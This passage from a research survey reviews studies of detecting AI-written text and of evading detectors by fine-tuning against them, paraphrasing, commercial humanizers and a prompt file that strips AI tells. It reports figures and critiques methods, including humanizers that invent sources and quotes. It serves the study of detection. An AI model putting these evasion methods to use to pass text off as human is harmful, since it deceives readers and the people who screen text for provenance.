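Switching to another company's model had a smaller effect. One expert who had never used Claude caught 80% of its articles, down from 96.7% for GPT-4o, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch, up from none. This expert relied on vocabulary more than the others. Three other experts who had never used Claude each caught at least 96.7% of its articles.

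No model in the study is newer than 2024, so the results can't show whether the same experts would recognize Opus 5.5 or Astra. Their guidebook lists "delve" and "tapestry" as signs of machine text, but The Economist found that chatbots had since dropped or cut back on these words. Newer studies don't necessarily test newer models. Loth and colleagues published in 2026 but used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models. The best evidence that the skill could last is that four of the five experts caught at least 90% of the o1-Pro articles without having seen the model before.

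## Fine-tuning experiments that remove tells

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study read articles that o1-Pro had been told to disguise. Fine-tuning is a stronger test because it changes how the model writes by default. It can even reverse some effects of post-training. Xu and colleagues cite a case in which light fine-tuning turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B back into something like a base model.

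Some researchers fine-tune a model to imitate human text, and others fine-tune it to get a lower score from a detector. These goals are different, because a model can fool a detector even as its writing becomes less like human text, and can still be caught when its writing becomes more similar.

### Training against a detector

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, trained models to raise the human-likeness score that a detector gives their text. The method is the preference training described earlier, with a detector in place of the human raters. It maximizes

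average human-likeness score − β × D

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The distance D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability that each model gives to the texts the new model writes:

D = average of ln(p_new / p_original)

If the two models write alike, D is 0. If the new model is typically twice as likely as the original to write the texts it produces, D is ln 2, or about 0.69.

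The penalty matters because detectors can mistake nonsense for human writing. When the team made the penalty very weak, one model wrote a passage that began like a neuroscience abstract and then moved on to two lost British battalions in Singapore. The detector GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.06 on that model's output, so it nearly always rated the machine text as more human than real human text.

To check how much the training had damaged a model, the team measured its perplexity on human web pages. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text:

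perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i based on the preceding tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

In the 2023 workshop version, Nicks and colleagues give the trade-off for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model they trained against an OpenAI detector. The last column converts the perplexity into a typical probability, which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

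| Model | Detector's AUROC | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 8.7 | 11.5% |
| Small departure allowed | 0.62 | 9.0 | 11.1% |
| Larger departure allowed | 0.30 | 9.9 | 10.1% |

A very small loss in predictive performance made the detector nearly useless. At a score of 0.30, its rankings would have been more accurate if reversed.

Perplexity on web pages is only an indirect measure of how well the model writes. The team also asked people to compare 182 pairs of passages, one by the original model and one by a model trained against the commercial detector Originality. The original won 61% of the judgments. Each pair had two judges, who both preferred the original in 41% of cases, both preferred the retrained model in 19%, and disagreed on the rest. The training therefore made the writing worse, but not by much.

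Training a model to fool one detector sometimes helped it evade others, but not always. The model trained against OpenAI's detector also lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69. Training against Winston, another commercial detector, lowered Winston's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.20, but the median AUROC across five detectors rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.78. That model had probably learned to exploit a weakness specific to Winston, and a reader might not have noticed any change in its style.

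Most of these tests started from a base model, which has few assistant habits to lose, but two smaller tests used chatbots. Training a Llama chatbot lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's detector on its essays from 0.83 to 0.26. At a false positive rate of 1%, Originality detected 89% of short stories by Zephyr, another chatbot, before training, 32% after one round of training, and 23% after a second.

Nicks and colleagues concluded that people should stop relying on detectors. Their experiments showed that anyone who can query a detector often enough can train a model to evade it, though they tested models and detectors that are now several generations old. Later researchers extended this work, some by training models on human writing instead of against a detector, and others by studying which signs of machine authorship survive this kind of training.

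### Training on human text

*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues, 2025) trained two chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B, to prefer human-written articles over their own articles with the same titles. One version of the training used randomly chosen pairs of articles, and a guided version used the pairs that differed most on ten measurable features, such as word length. Neither version used a commercial or published detector in training.

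The team then tested several detectors on BBC-style news and reported F1 scores, which are 1 when every label is correct. After random-pair training, Binoculars' score on Llama's articles fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the same score a detector would get by labeling every text human in a half-human, half-machine collection.

The team also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the machine articles were from human ones on 18 linguistic features. The table shows how many features moved closer to human writing, along with the scores of two detectors, the published MAGE and a classifier that the team had trained on the original model's articles.

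| Model and training | Features closer to human (of 18) | MAGE, before and after | Team's classifier, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random pairs | 5 | 0.76 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.52 |
| Llama, guided | 9 | 0.76 → 0.47 | 1.00 → 0.75 |
| Gemma, random pairs | 11 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma, guided | 15 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

The detectors' performance dropped most on the version of Llama that moved away from human writing on 13 of the 18 features. Its use of proper nouns and the variety of words in short passages moved closer to human writing, but its sentence length, word length, punctuation and share of adjectives moved further away. Gemma's guided version moved closer on word length, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, yet the classifier still caught nearly all of its articles. With only two models, the pattern could be a coincidence, and the detector RADAR doesn't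 follow it. A plausible explanation is that a trained detector may miss a new style even if it is less human than the old one, just as it may miss base-model text that it never learned to recognize.

Pedrotti and colleagues describe the new texts as more human-like, which is truer of Gemma than of Llama. Their overall measure of the separation between human and machine articles suggests a more modest change, from 0.763 before training to 0.764 after random-pair training and 0.714 after guided training.

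They also showed people pairs of articles and asked which one a machine wrote. Most raters were right 40% to 60% of the time, both before and after the models were fine-tuned, and they rarely agreed with each other. Llama's articles became somewhat easier to spot and Gemma's somewhat harder. These changes match the feature counts better than the detector scores, but they may be due to chance because most raters were close to guessing.

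Short, informal texts gave clearer results. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned models on real tweets and had them write tweets about controversial topics such as Brexit and climate change. They compared each feature in human and machine tweets on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent difference and positive values mean the machine tweets had more of it.

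| Feature | Original GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Present-tense verbs | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

After fine-tuning, nearly all the differences between the model's tweets and human tweets shrank, but the model went from using too many hashtags to too few. Human readers correctly identified the source of 61.2% of the tweets with the original model and only 53.9% with the fine-tuned one. The figure for GPTZero fell from 94.5% to 49.4%.

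A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets could still identify them with 71.6% accuracy, down from 99.9% for the original model. An outsider would rarely have such tweets to train on, because people who run influence campaigns keep their models private. Classifiers trained on the original models' tweets did little better than chance on the fine-tuned models' tweets.

When a company sells access to a model, detector builders can collect its output. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its detector caught 39.5% of mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra before it was trained on any Astra text. After retraining on a small amount of text from Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it caught 78.9%. A public model's new style may therefore escape detectors only for a while, but a private fine-tuned model could escape them for much longer.

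Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, are more skeptical that fine-tuning makes text humanlike. They had nine open models imitate real people's replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even when they combined their best methods, a classifier could tell the replies from human ones 70% to 80% of the time. They stress how much a classifier with the right examples can detect. Dawkins and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar figure, 71.6%, in their study of tweets, emphasizing how little an outsider can detect.

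The skeptics also tracked which clues the classifiers used. On X, hashtags and emojis were among the strongest clues at first. Once better prompts and fine-tuning reduced those differences, average word length became the most useful clue, and differences in emotional language persisted. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. Showing a model examples of the person's earlier posts more reliably made it harder to detect.

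More human-looking replies were also less similar in meaning to what the person had actually written. On Bluesky, the typical similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Pagan and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding human and staying faithful to the content. This is a problem for someone simulating a particular person, but it may not matter to someone who only wants a believable reply, since a person could answer the same post in many ways.

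### Moving too far

A model can overshoot when it learns to drop a habit, as GPT-4o did with hashtags. Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, measured this for models that rewrite AI prose in a human style. For each of 11 markers, the study calculates how much of the distance from AI to human writing the rewritten text has covered:

shift = (rewritten − AI) / (human − AI)

A value of 1 means the text has reached the human average, a value above 1 means it has gone past it, and a negative value means it has moved away from it. Paneru caps the values at −1 and 2.

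| Average per passage | AI text | BART-large | Mistral-7B | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 41.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| Contractions | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Commas | 3.38 | 2.58 | 4.43 | 2.66 |
| Letters per word | 5.84 | 5.09 | 5.16 | 5.09 |
| Share of different words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Mistral-7B had the higher average shift, 1.28 against 0.83 for the much smaller BART-large. But it reached the cap of 2 on five markers and used more commas when it should have used fewer. Paneru argues that a model can get a high average shift by changing a lot, whether or not it reaches the target.

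The argument is sound, but much of Mistral's overshoot comes from its passages being too long. Longer passages contain more commas and repeat more words. Per 100 words, the AI text has about 8.1 commas, Mistral's has 5.7 and the human text has 5.2, so Mistral did move toward the human rate. It still used contractions about 50% more often than people did.

Paneru had told the models that produced the AI text to write formally and avoid contractions, so these instructions partly created the study's most striking marker, the difference in contractions. Mistral also had far less training than BART-large, so the comparison can't show which kind of model is better at this task. Paneru used only automatic measures, so the study can't show whether readers would find either model's prose more human.

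### Models trained on one author's books

Paneru's target was an average of many human writers, which no individual writer matches exactly. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* instead targeted the style of one well-known author at a time. In the study, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs competed with chatbots to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

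In the first round, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The table gives the probability that a reader chose the machine excerpt, calculated for the first round from the paper's odds ratios.

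| Judgment | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The paper's odds ratios make the effect look larger than these probabilities do. For the experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so it corresponds to a 74% probability of choosing the machine's.

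In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases in the first round and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures are close to what the table's probabilities would give if a majority of three experts decided each case. In interviews afterwards, the experts said they had lost confidence in their own taste when they learned which writing they had preferred.

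The detectors' results changed even more than the readers' did. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero's rate fell from 91% to zero. Neither flagged any human excerpt. But each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the 3% is one text out of 30, and the true rate could be several times higher.

Clichés partly explain why the experts changed their minds. In the first round, the more confidently the detector Pangram identified an excerpt as machine-written, the less likely the experts were to choose it. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this link before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterward, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removed the stylistic quirks rather than just hiding them from the detector.

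The conclusion is plausible, but the analysis supports it only weakly. Once Pangram gives nearly every excerpt a low score, clichés have little variation left to explain. Even in the first round, clichés and two other measured features explained only about a quarter of the link. Experts also disliked something in the machine prose that the study did not identify. General readers did not share this dislike and slightly preferred the machines' writing even in the first round.

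The contest was also uneven, because the human writers worked from 20 sample passages while each fine-tuned model had learned from everything its author had published. The two rounds also used different authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change. Still, a jump from 27% to 58% among trained readers is hard to explain without it. Training can remove the clichés and flat tone that readers associate with AI, at least in short excerpts.

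Prompting with a sample of an author's writing may lower detector scores too. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) found that scores from one commercial detector fell steeply, but they had no ordinary rewrites for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the drop came from the author's style.

### Traces that survive

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) repeated the kind of training that Nicks and colleagues had used and looked for tells it had not removed. They used a detector called StyleDetect, which compares a new text with 100 samples of machine writing, using a neural network that places texts by the same author close together, whatever the topic. The table shows the average AUROC for Reddit comments written by three models.

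| Training | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT defeated both detectors that measure how predictable the wording is, but it barely affected StyleDetect. Even training against StyleDetect itself made almost no difference. StyleDetect had an advantage in this comparison, because its samples came from the same model before the training. But a similar tool that had the same samples and compared their meaning reached only 0.67, so the samples alone can't explain the result. StyleDetect also worked fairly well with samples from a different model, which suggests that chatbots share much of their style.

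StyleDetect does not report which features it relies on, but some of the surviving traces are visible. After training against a detector, one model described a fantasy series as "a testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative" and another text as "a captivating cookbook adventure". A person who knows the usual tells would be suspicious of both, even though the model had learned to satisfy the detector.

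Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that such training fails to hide the style because "human" is too vague a target. People write in many different ways, and a model can become less machine-like by one measure without writing like any of them. The team therefore built a system that rewrites machine text in one particular person's style and also learns to avoid detection. In one example, it turned a chatbot's polite comment about suspense into "I was so pumped waiting to see those scenes". None of the nine detectors, including three that use style, could reliably identify the system's texts when given one at a time.

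The system was less successful when the detectors averaged their scores over several texts from the same source. Averaging cancels much of the chance variation between texts and keeps any consistent difference, however small. The table shows the best detector's results on blog posts by three newer models, measured by a version of the AUROC that counts only false positive rates of up to 1%. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

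| Number of blog texts | Unaltered machine text | Rewritten in a person's style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of texts needed for detection depends heavily on the kind of text. With ten texts, the best detector reached only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. The system had been trained on Reddit comments, and in the main experiment its comments remained hard to detect even in groups of 50, but five comments were enough to detect a model trained only against a detector. All of these texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the numbers don't carry over directly to essays or articles.

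The researchers recommend judging a source by many texts instead of one. They note that teachers often have a student's earlier essays and that websites keep their users' past posts. The method works best if a machine wrote most of the texts. If a student used a chatbot for one essay out of ten, the nine human essays would lower the average, and even a high average would not show which essay the chatbot wrote.

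## Tests of paraphrasing and humanizing tools

A second program can reword a finished text while keeping most of its content. This is easier than fine-tuning a model, which takes training examples, computing time and some skill. Many websites sell rewriting as a service to students and marketers. Researchers have tested such rewriting since early 2023, and their results differ so much that the same detector caught nearly all the humanized texts in one study and almost none in another.

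### A paraphraser trained on translated novels

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and trained it on foreign novels that have more than one English translation. Two translators' versions of a paragraph have nearly the same content but different words and sentence breaks, so each pair is an example of a paraphrase. The team also shuffled the sentences in one version of each pair to teach the model to reorder sentences as well as reword them. Most earlier paraphrasers handled one sentence at a time, while DIPPER can rewrite a whole paragraph and take the surrounding text into account.

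The team had three language models write 300-token passages and put each passage through DIPPER once. They set each detector's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of human texts. The table shows how many passages by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the detectors still caught. Light rewriting changed about a fifth of the words, and heavy rewriting about three-fifths.

| Rewriting | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | GPTZero | Passed the meaning check |
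|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 21.6% | 13.9% | – |
| Light | 28.7% | 19.2% | 9.1% | 99.2% |
| Heavy | 8.7% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 96.9% |
| Heavy, with sentences reordered | 4.6% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 94.3% |

Before rewriting, DetectGPT flagged machine texts at about 70 times the rate of human texts. The heaviest rewriting cut that ratio to less than five. If machines write 20% of all texts, the probability that a flagged text is machine-written falls from 95% to 53%.

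DetectGPT's drop is the best-known result, but it makes paraphrasing look more damaging to detection than it was at the time. DetectGPT worked well only on text from GPT-2, an old, small model. With the cutoff at 1%, it caught none of the GPT-3.5 passages even before they were paraphrased. The other two detectors in the table missed most of the machine text from the start.

To check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, the researchers used software that scores how similar two paragraphs are. Random paragraphs from the same novel scored 0.09 on average, and two translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76. A paraphrase passed if it scored above 0.76. The team's human evaluators also found that the paraphrases usually kept the meaning. This kind of score reflects a paragraph's subject and general claims, so it hardly changes when a paraphrase gets one date wrong or leaves out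 a name.

Krishna and colleagues also found that watermarks survived paraphrasing better than the other signals. They proposed that companies store their chatbots' output so that a suspicious text could be compared with it.

### Newer detectors and the length of the text

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a newer generation of detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models write matching ones. They then ran every machine passage through a commercial humanizer. The table shows the share of machine passages that each detector missed before and after humanizing, averaged over the four models.

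| Kind of text | Average length in words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 80 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 1.0% → 6.6% | 3.3% → 65.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% → 1.3% | 3.3% → 12.0% | 4.0% → 63.3% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0.4% → 0.9% | 0.7% → 3.2% | 2.4% → 52.1% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.2% → 2.4% | 0.4% → 5.7% | 0.8% → 46.8% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 6.5% | 0% → 56.0% |
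| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% → 0% | 0.2% → 3.3% | 1.0% → 57.3% |

These three detectors flagged at most 2.4% of any kind of human passage. The fourth, an open classifier that OpenAI built to recognize GPT-2, flagged between 31% and 78%, too many for it to be useful even on text that no humanizer had changed.

Pangram's few misses were all in the shorter kinds of text, while GPTZero missed about half of the humanized passages or more at every length. A longer text helps a detector only if some difference between machine and human text remains after humanizing. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) shows that the number of tokens a detector needs is proportional to 1/(μ₁ − μ₀)², where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores per token of machine and human text. If rewriting halves the difference, the detector needs four times as much text. Very short texts are harder to detect even without rewriting. Among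 unhumanized machine passages of under 50 words, Pangram missed about 2% and GPTZero nearly 10%.

The error rates on the original passages are probably too low for all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cutoff for each detector and each kind of text after seeing the scores. Someone screening unfamiliar texts couldn't do this. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's cutoff was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. With a cutoff of 0.5 for all texts, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1% to 3% of the original machine passages, depending on which model wrote them, while Originality.ai missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4.

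University of Chicago research centers and a Google Cloud program supported the work, and both researchers declared no conflict of interest. But they tested only one humanizer, so the study can't show whether Pangram would do as well against others.

### How commercial humanizers work

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, examined 19 paraphrasing and humanizing tools. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of machine text, so they had an interest in showing that detection still works. They read samples from each tool and found two main approaches. Some tools replace words with synonyms and leave the sentences mostly unchanged, which preserves the content but sometimes introduces a word that doesn't fit. Others are language models prompted or fine-tuned to write like a person. They produce smoother text but add and drop more content.

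The team sorted the tools by how well their output read and how much of the meaning it kept, without considering whether it fooled detectors. Eight tools were in the top group, four in the middle and seven at the bottom. The worst ones inserted rows of question marks mid-sentence or cited a nonexistent source, "(Westwood, 2013)".

GPT-4o then compared original and humanized samples and chose the more fluent version. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the top group, 15% for the middle and 3% for the bottom. GPT-4o may be biased toward chatbot prose, which would lower the score of any tool that removes chatbot habits, but that bias can't explain the difference between the groups.

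Masrour and colleagues also compared detectors on student essays, fixing each detector's false positive rate at 5%. Humanizing lowered GPTZero's detection rate from 99.7% to 60.0% and lowered the rate for Binoculars, an open detector, from 94.2% to 28.2%. Pangram's own detector caught 95.7% of the humanized essays when trained without humanized text, and 98.3% after the team added humanized examples to its training data.

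The gain looks much larger at the detector's ordinary cutoff of 0.5, where the share of humanized essays it caught rose from 73.1% to 97.5%. But its false positive rate also rose, from 0.27% to 3.4%, which means it would wrongly flag about 340 of every 10,000 essays by students who had used no AI, up from 27. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the detector flagging more essays of every kind.

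Finally, the team attacked its own detector by fine-tuning GPT-4o on humanized texts that had evaded it. The detector still caught 93.2% of the essays that this new humanizer rewrote. This was a mild test, because the humanizer learned from a fixed set of past successes. Nicks and colleagues had used a stronger attack, training their models directly on a detector's scores.

### Audits from 2026

Two academic teams tested another company's humanizer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The team had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, and then humanized the results. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested humanized versions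 of machine-written reviews of computer science papers. The next table compares the share of machine texts that detectors flagged in these studies with the overall averages from Jabarian and Imas.

| Study | Kind of text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Six everyday kinds | 99.9% → 99.1% | 98.6% → 43.8% |
| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews | 100% → 44.6% | 96.7% → 86.7% |
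| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2023–2025 | 86.5% → 3.4% | 61.6% → 3.9% |

The figures for the abstracts start lower because they include human abstracts that Gemini only polished. Pangram flagged 97.3% of the entirely new abstracts before humanizing. It labeled another 48.2% of the humanized peer reviews "Mixed", meaning partly human and partly machine. A conference that banned all AI use could treat that label as a violation too, and would then catch 92.8% of the humanized reviews.

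Pangram's average score for abstracts after humanizing was only 0.03 to 0.04 out of 1, which the "Mixed" label doesn't explain. Neither does favoritism, since Pangram had given Karr's team the use of its software and still did badly. The two teams used different texts and different versions of Pangram, and may have used different versions or modes of the humanizer. Abstracts may also be harder to detect. Using detector versions from June 2026, the research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in text that hadn't been rewritten. When three new models wrote in the style of a particular author, three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall but 24% to 29% of the scientific ones. With plain requests, the detectors missed 1% at most. Scientific prose is formal and follows strict conventions, which may give detectors fewer clues.

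A humanizer's success may also be short-lived. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard of 11 humanizers tested against seven commercial detectors in October 2026. The humanizer from the company in the two academic studies did worst, with the detectors giving its output an average 13% probability of being human. Detector companies may have trained on its output, although a different mode of the tool or different source texts could also explain the change.

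Humanizing can make machine text easier to detect. Wang and colleagues had models rewrite US government texts in a stereotypical AI style, then humanized the results with an open tool. The AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.54 to 0.65, and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69. In the peer review study, however, humanizing reduced the detection rate of both detectors to zero. Wang and colleagues also asked Jev, a general-purpose model, who had written each government text. It outperformed the other detectors, with an AUROC of 0.94 before humanizing and 0.86 after, but at a cutoff of 0.5 it also flagged 24% of the human originals.

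Average results like these are a poor guide to how a detector performs against someone looking for its weak spots. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist tested Pangram this way and got it to label 86% of 588 machine samples as human, but was fairly impressed by how well it resisted other attacks.

### Wikipedia's list becomes an instruction file

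Commercial humanizers are sold mainly as a way to evade detectors. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released a free tool aimed at the tells themselves. Chen's *Humanizer* is a text file of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to avoid 24 patterns from Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing. Ars Technica's report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, quotes Chen as saying "you can just tell your LLM to… not do that". More than 1,600 people bookmarked the file on the code-sharing site GitHub within about two days.

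Ars Technica tried the file briefly and found that Claude's output became more casual and less precise. The outlet warned that the file would not make the text more factual and might make Claude worse at programming.

A later version of the file, which comes with the AI agent Hermes, has 34 patterns, each with a passage before and after editing. It also tells the model to add personality. In one example, the unedited passage is a flat report on AI agents that wrote three million lines of code. It includes the line "some developers were impressed while others were skeptical" and ends by calling the implications unclear. The edited version opens with "I genuinely don't know how to feel about this one" and adds that half the developers "are losing their minds".

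The edit removes the even sentence lengths, the impersonal tone and the stock ending. But the new version still divides developers into two camps and takes no side, guessing that the truth is "somewhere boring in the middle". It also adds "genuinely", one of the words that set Claude Opus 5 apart from its successor. The model also made up the personality, describing mixed feelings that the person who publishes the text may never have had.

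Some of the file's advice may improve the prose but makes it less like human writing. It recommends shortening "in order to", a phrase that Wikipedia's editors associate with human contributors. It also treats the passive voice as a chatbot habit, although *Do LLMs write like humans?* found that GPT-4o used one kind of passive less than people did.

### Fixing a fault or hiding it

Whether an edit fixes anything depends on why the tell was there. A rewrite can correct a fault in the wording. For example, cutting "it is important to note that" removes padding and loses nothing, as does cutting a strained metaphor that the next sentence explains.

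Other tells are signs that the writer didn't know something. The file's example of a vague attribution is about the Haolai River in China. The first version says that "experts believe it plays a crucial role in the regional ecosystem". The edited version says that several fish species live only there, "according to a 2019 survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences", but the first version doesn't mention fish, a survey or the academy.

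The new sentence is much better if the survey exists and contains that finding, because readers can look it up. But if a model made it up to follow the pattern, the sentence is much worse than the vague version, where readers could at least see that no source was named. The edited sentence looks researched, and an editor who checks for "experts believe" will no longer stop at it.

Another example has the same problem. The original sentence describes a company's founding as not well documented and dates it to "sometime in the 1990s". The edited version gives the year as 1994 and cites the company's registration documents. Such hedges are a well-known chatbot habit, but this one was also a fair description of the information the model had. The file includes an instruction to keep the meaning, but both examples change it. A model that can't search for sources has to invent them to follow these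 examples.

A useful test is whether the edit needs information that the original text doesn't contain. If it does, someone who has that information can fix the fault, but a program that has only the text can either delete the claim, which is honest, or hide the fact that the information is missing. For example, removing the word "crucial" from an article doesn't correct its false claims.

### Errors and new habits

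Even a tool that only rewords a text can change its facts. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that lists the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in a text and checks whether they appear in the rewritten version. They ran it on the output of the 11 humanizers on the October leaderboard. Of the 33 AI-written source texts, 20 contained at least one such detail, and the tools changed or dropped details in 35% to 65% of those.

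Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and many of these were harmless. Nine of the 15 quoted phrases were things like sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion, rather than anyone's actual words. The tools changed or dropped at least one number or name in 11% to 58% of the texts, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least 20%.

The open humanizer that the team used on the government texts preserved facts better, keeping at least 97% of the numbers and names. But it reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quoted phrases, most of which were statements by named people, although it was instructed to leave quotations alone. Changing a person's quoted words is a serious error in a news article, but it would barely affect a measure of overall similarity.

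These counts are approximate. Only AI systems checked the program's accuracy, and one of them rejected five of the 31 changes it reviewed. The program also misses some errors. For example, it didn't flag one humanizer's change from "30–40%" to "30–50%" because the number 40 also appeared elsewhere in the text.

In the leaderboard results, the tools that evaded detectors best tended to keep fewer details, presumably because they change more of the text. The correlation between keeping details and evading detectors was −0.46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so the results don't settle whether the two are related. Even the tool that the detectors caught most easily altered details in 55% of the texts.

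Errors can also build up from one step to the next. Jabarian and Imas print several versions of a news report about a failed North Dakota bill to offer state legislators training in cultural understanding. Claude Sonnet 4's version quotes two senators who are not in the human report. The humanizer, which was meant to make the article look more human, kept both senators and added a state employee named Whitney Mangus. It also blamed the outcome on "a recent court loss", which neither earlier version mentions.

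Polishing a person's own text carries a milder form of this risk. Saha and colleagues found that chatbots asked only to improve the language of human peer reviews sometimes added new points, especially when they were also given the paper under review. Pangram labeled more of the reviews "AI" when this happened.

Humanizers also introduce patterns of their own. Masrour and colleagues describe one that breaks every sentence into single clauses and another that adds personal pronouns to impersonal text. In the study of abstracts, humanizing increased the average length from 180 words to 229, while the share of distinct words fell from 70% to 61%. Longer texts repeat more words, so the extra length accounts for some of this drop. Long words also became less common. In Jabarian and Imas's samples, the humanizer added two em dashes, an old tell, to GPT-4.1's version of the North Dakota story, which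 had none.

If many people use the same tool, the patterns it leaves in text can themselves become tells. This may already have happened with GPTZero in Saha and colleagues' peer review study. GPTZero gave the label "AI" to 3.0% of reviews that people had written and a chatbot had polished, and to 65.6% after a humanizer rewrote them. Pangram's rate hardly changed, from 3.0% to 3.6%. A reviewer who wrote every argument and used the humanizer only to avoid a false accusation would have become about 22 times as likely to be falsely accused by GPTZero.

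## What mathematics says about the limits of detection

Tests of humanizing tools can show that a particular detector failed on particular texts, but not whether a better detector would have succeeded. A few theorems apply to every possible detector, including human readers. They relate how often people and machines write each possible text to how well anyone could tell human text from machine text.

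### Total variation distance

Suppose that people and a chatbot answer a question with one of three words.

| Answer | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 20% |
| Sure | 40% | 40% |
| Certainly | 10% | 40% |

The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that the machine and the human write text x. Here TV is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3), or 0.3. TV is 0 if two sources write every text equally often, and 1 if they have no text in common.

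TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. Flagging "certainly" catches 40% of the chatbot's answers and 10% of the human ones, a gap of 30 points, and no other rule has a larger gap. If half of the answers come from the chatbot, this rule is wrong 35% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the formula for the lowest possible error rate in an even mix, ½ × (1 − TV). A more sophisticated detector can't do better, because the remaining errors come from texts that both sources produce.

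### A ceiling for every detector

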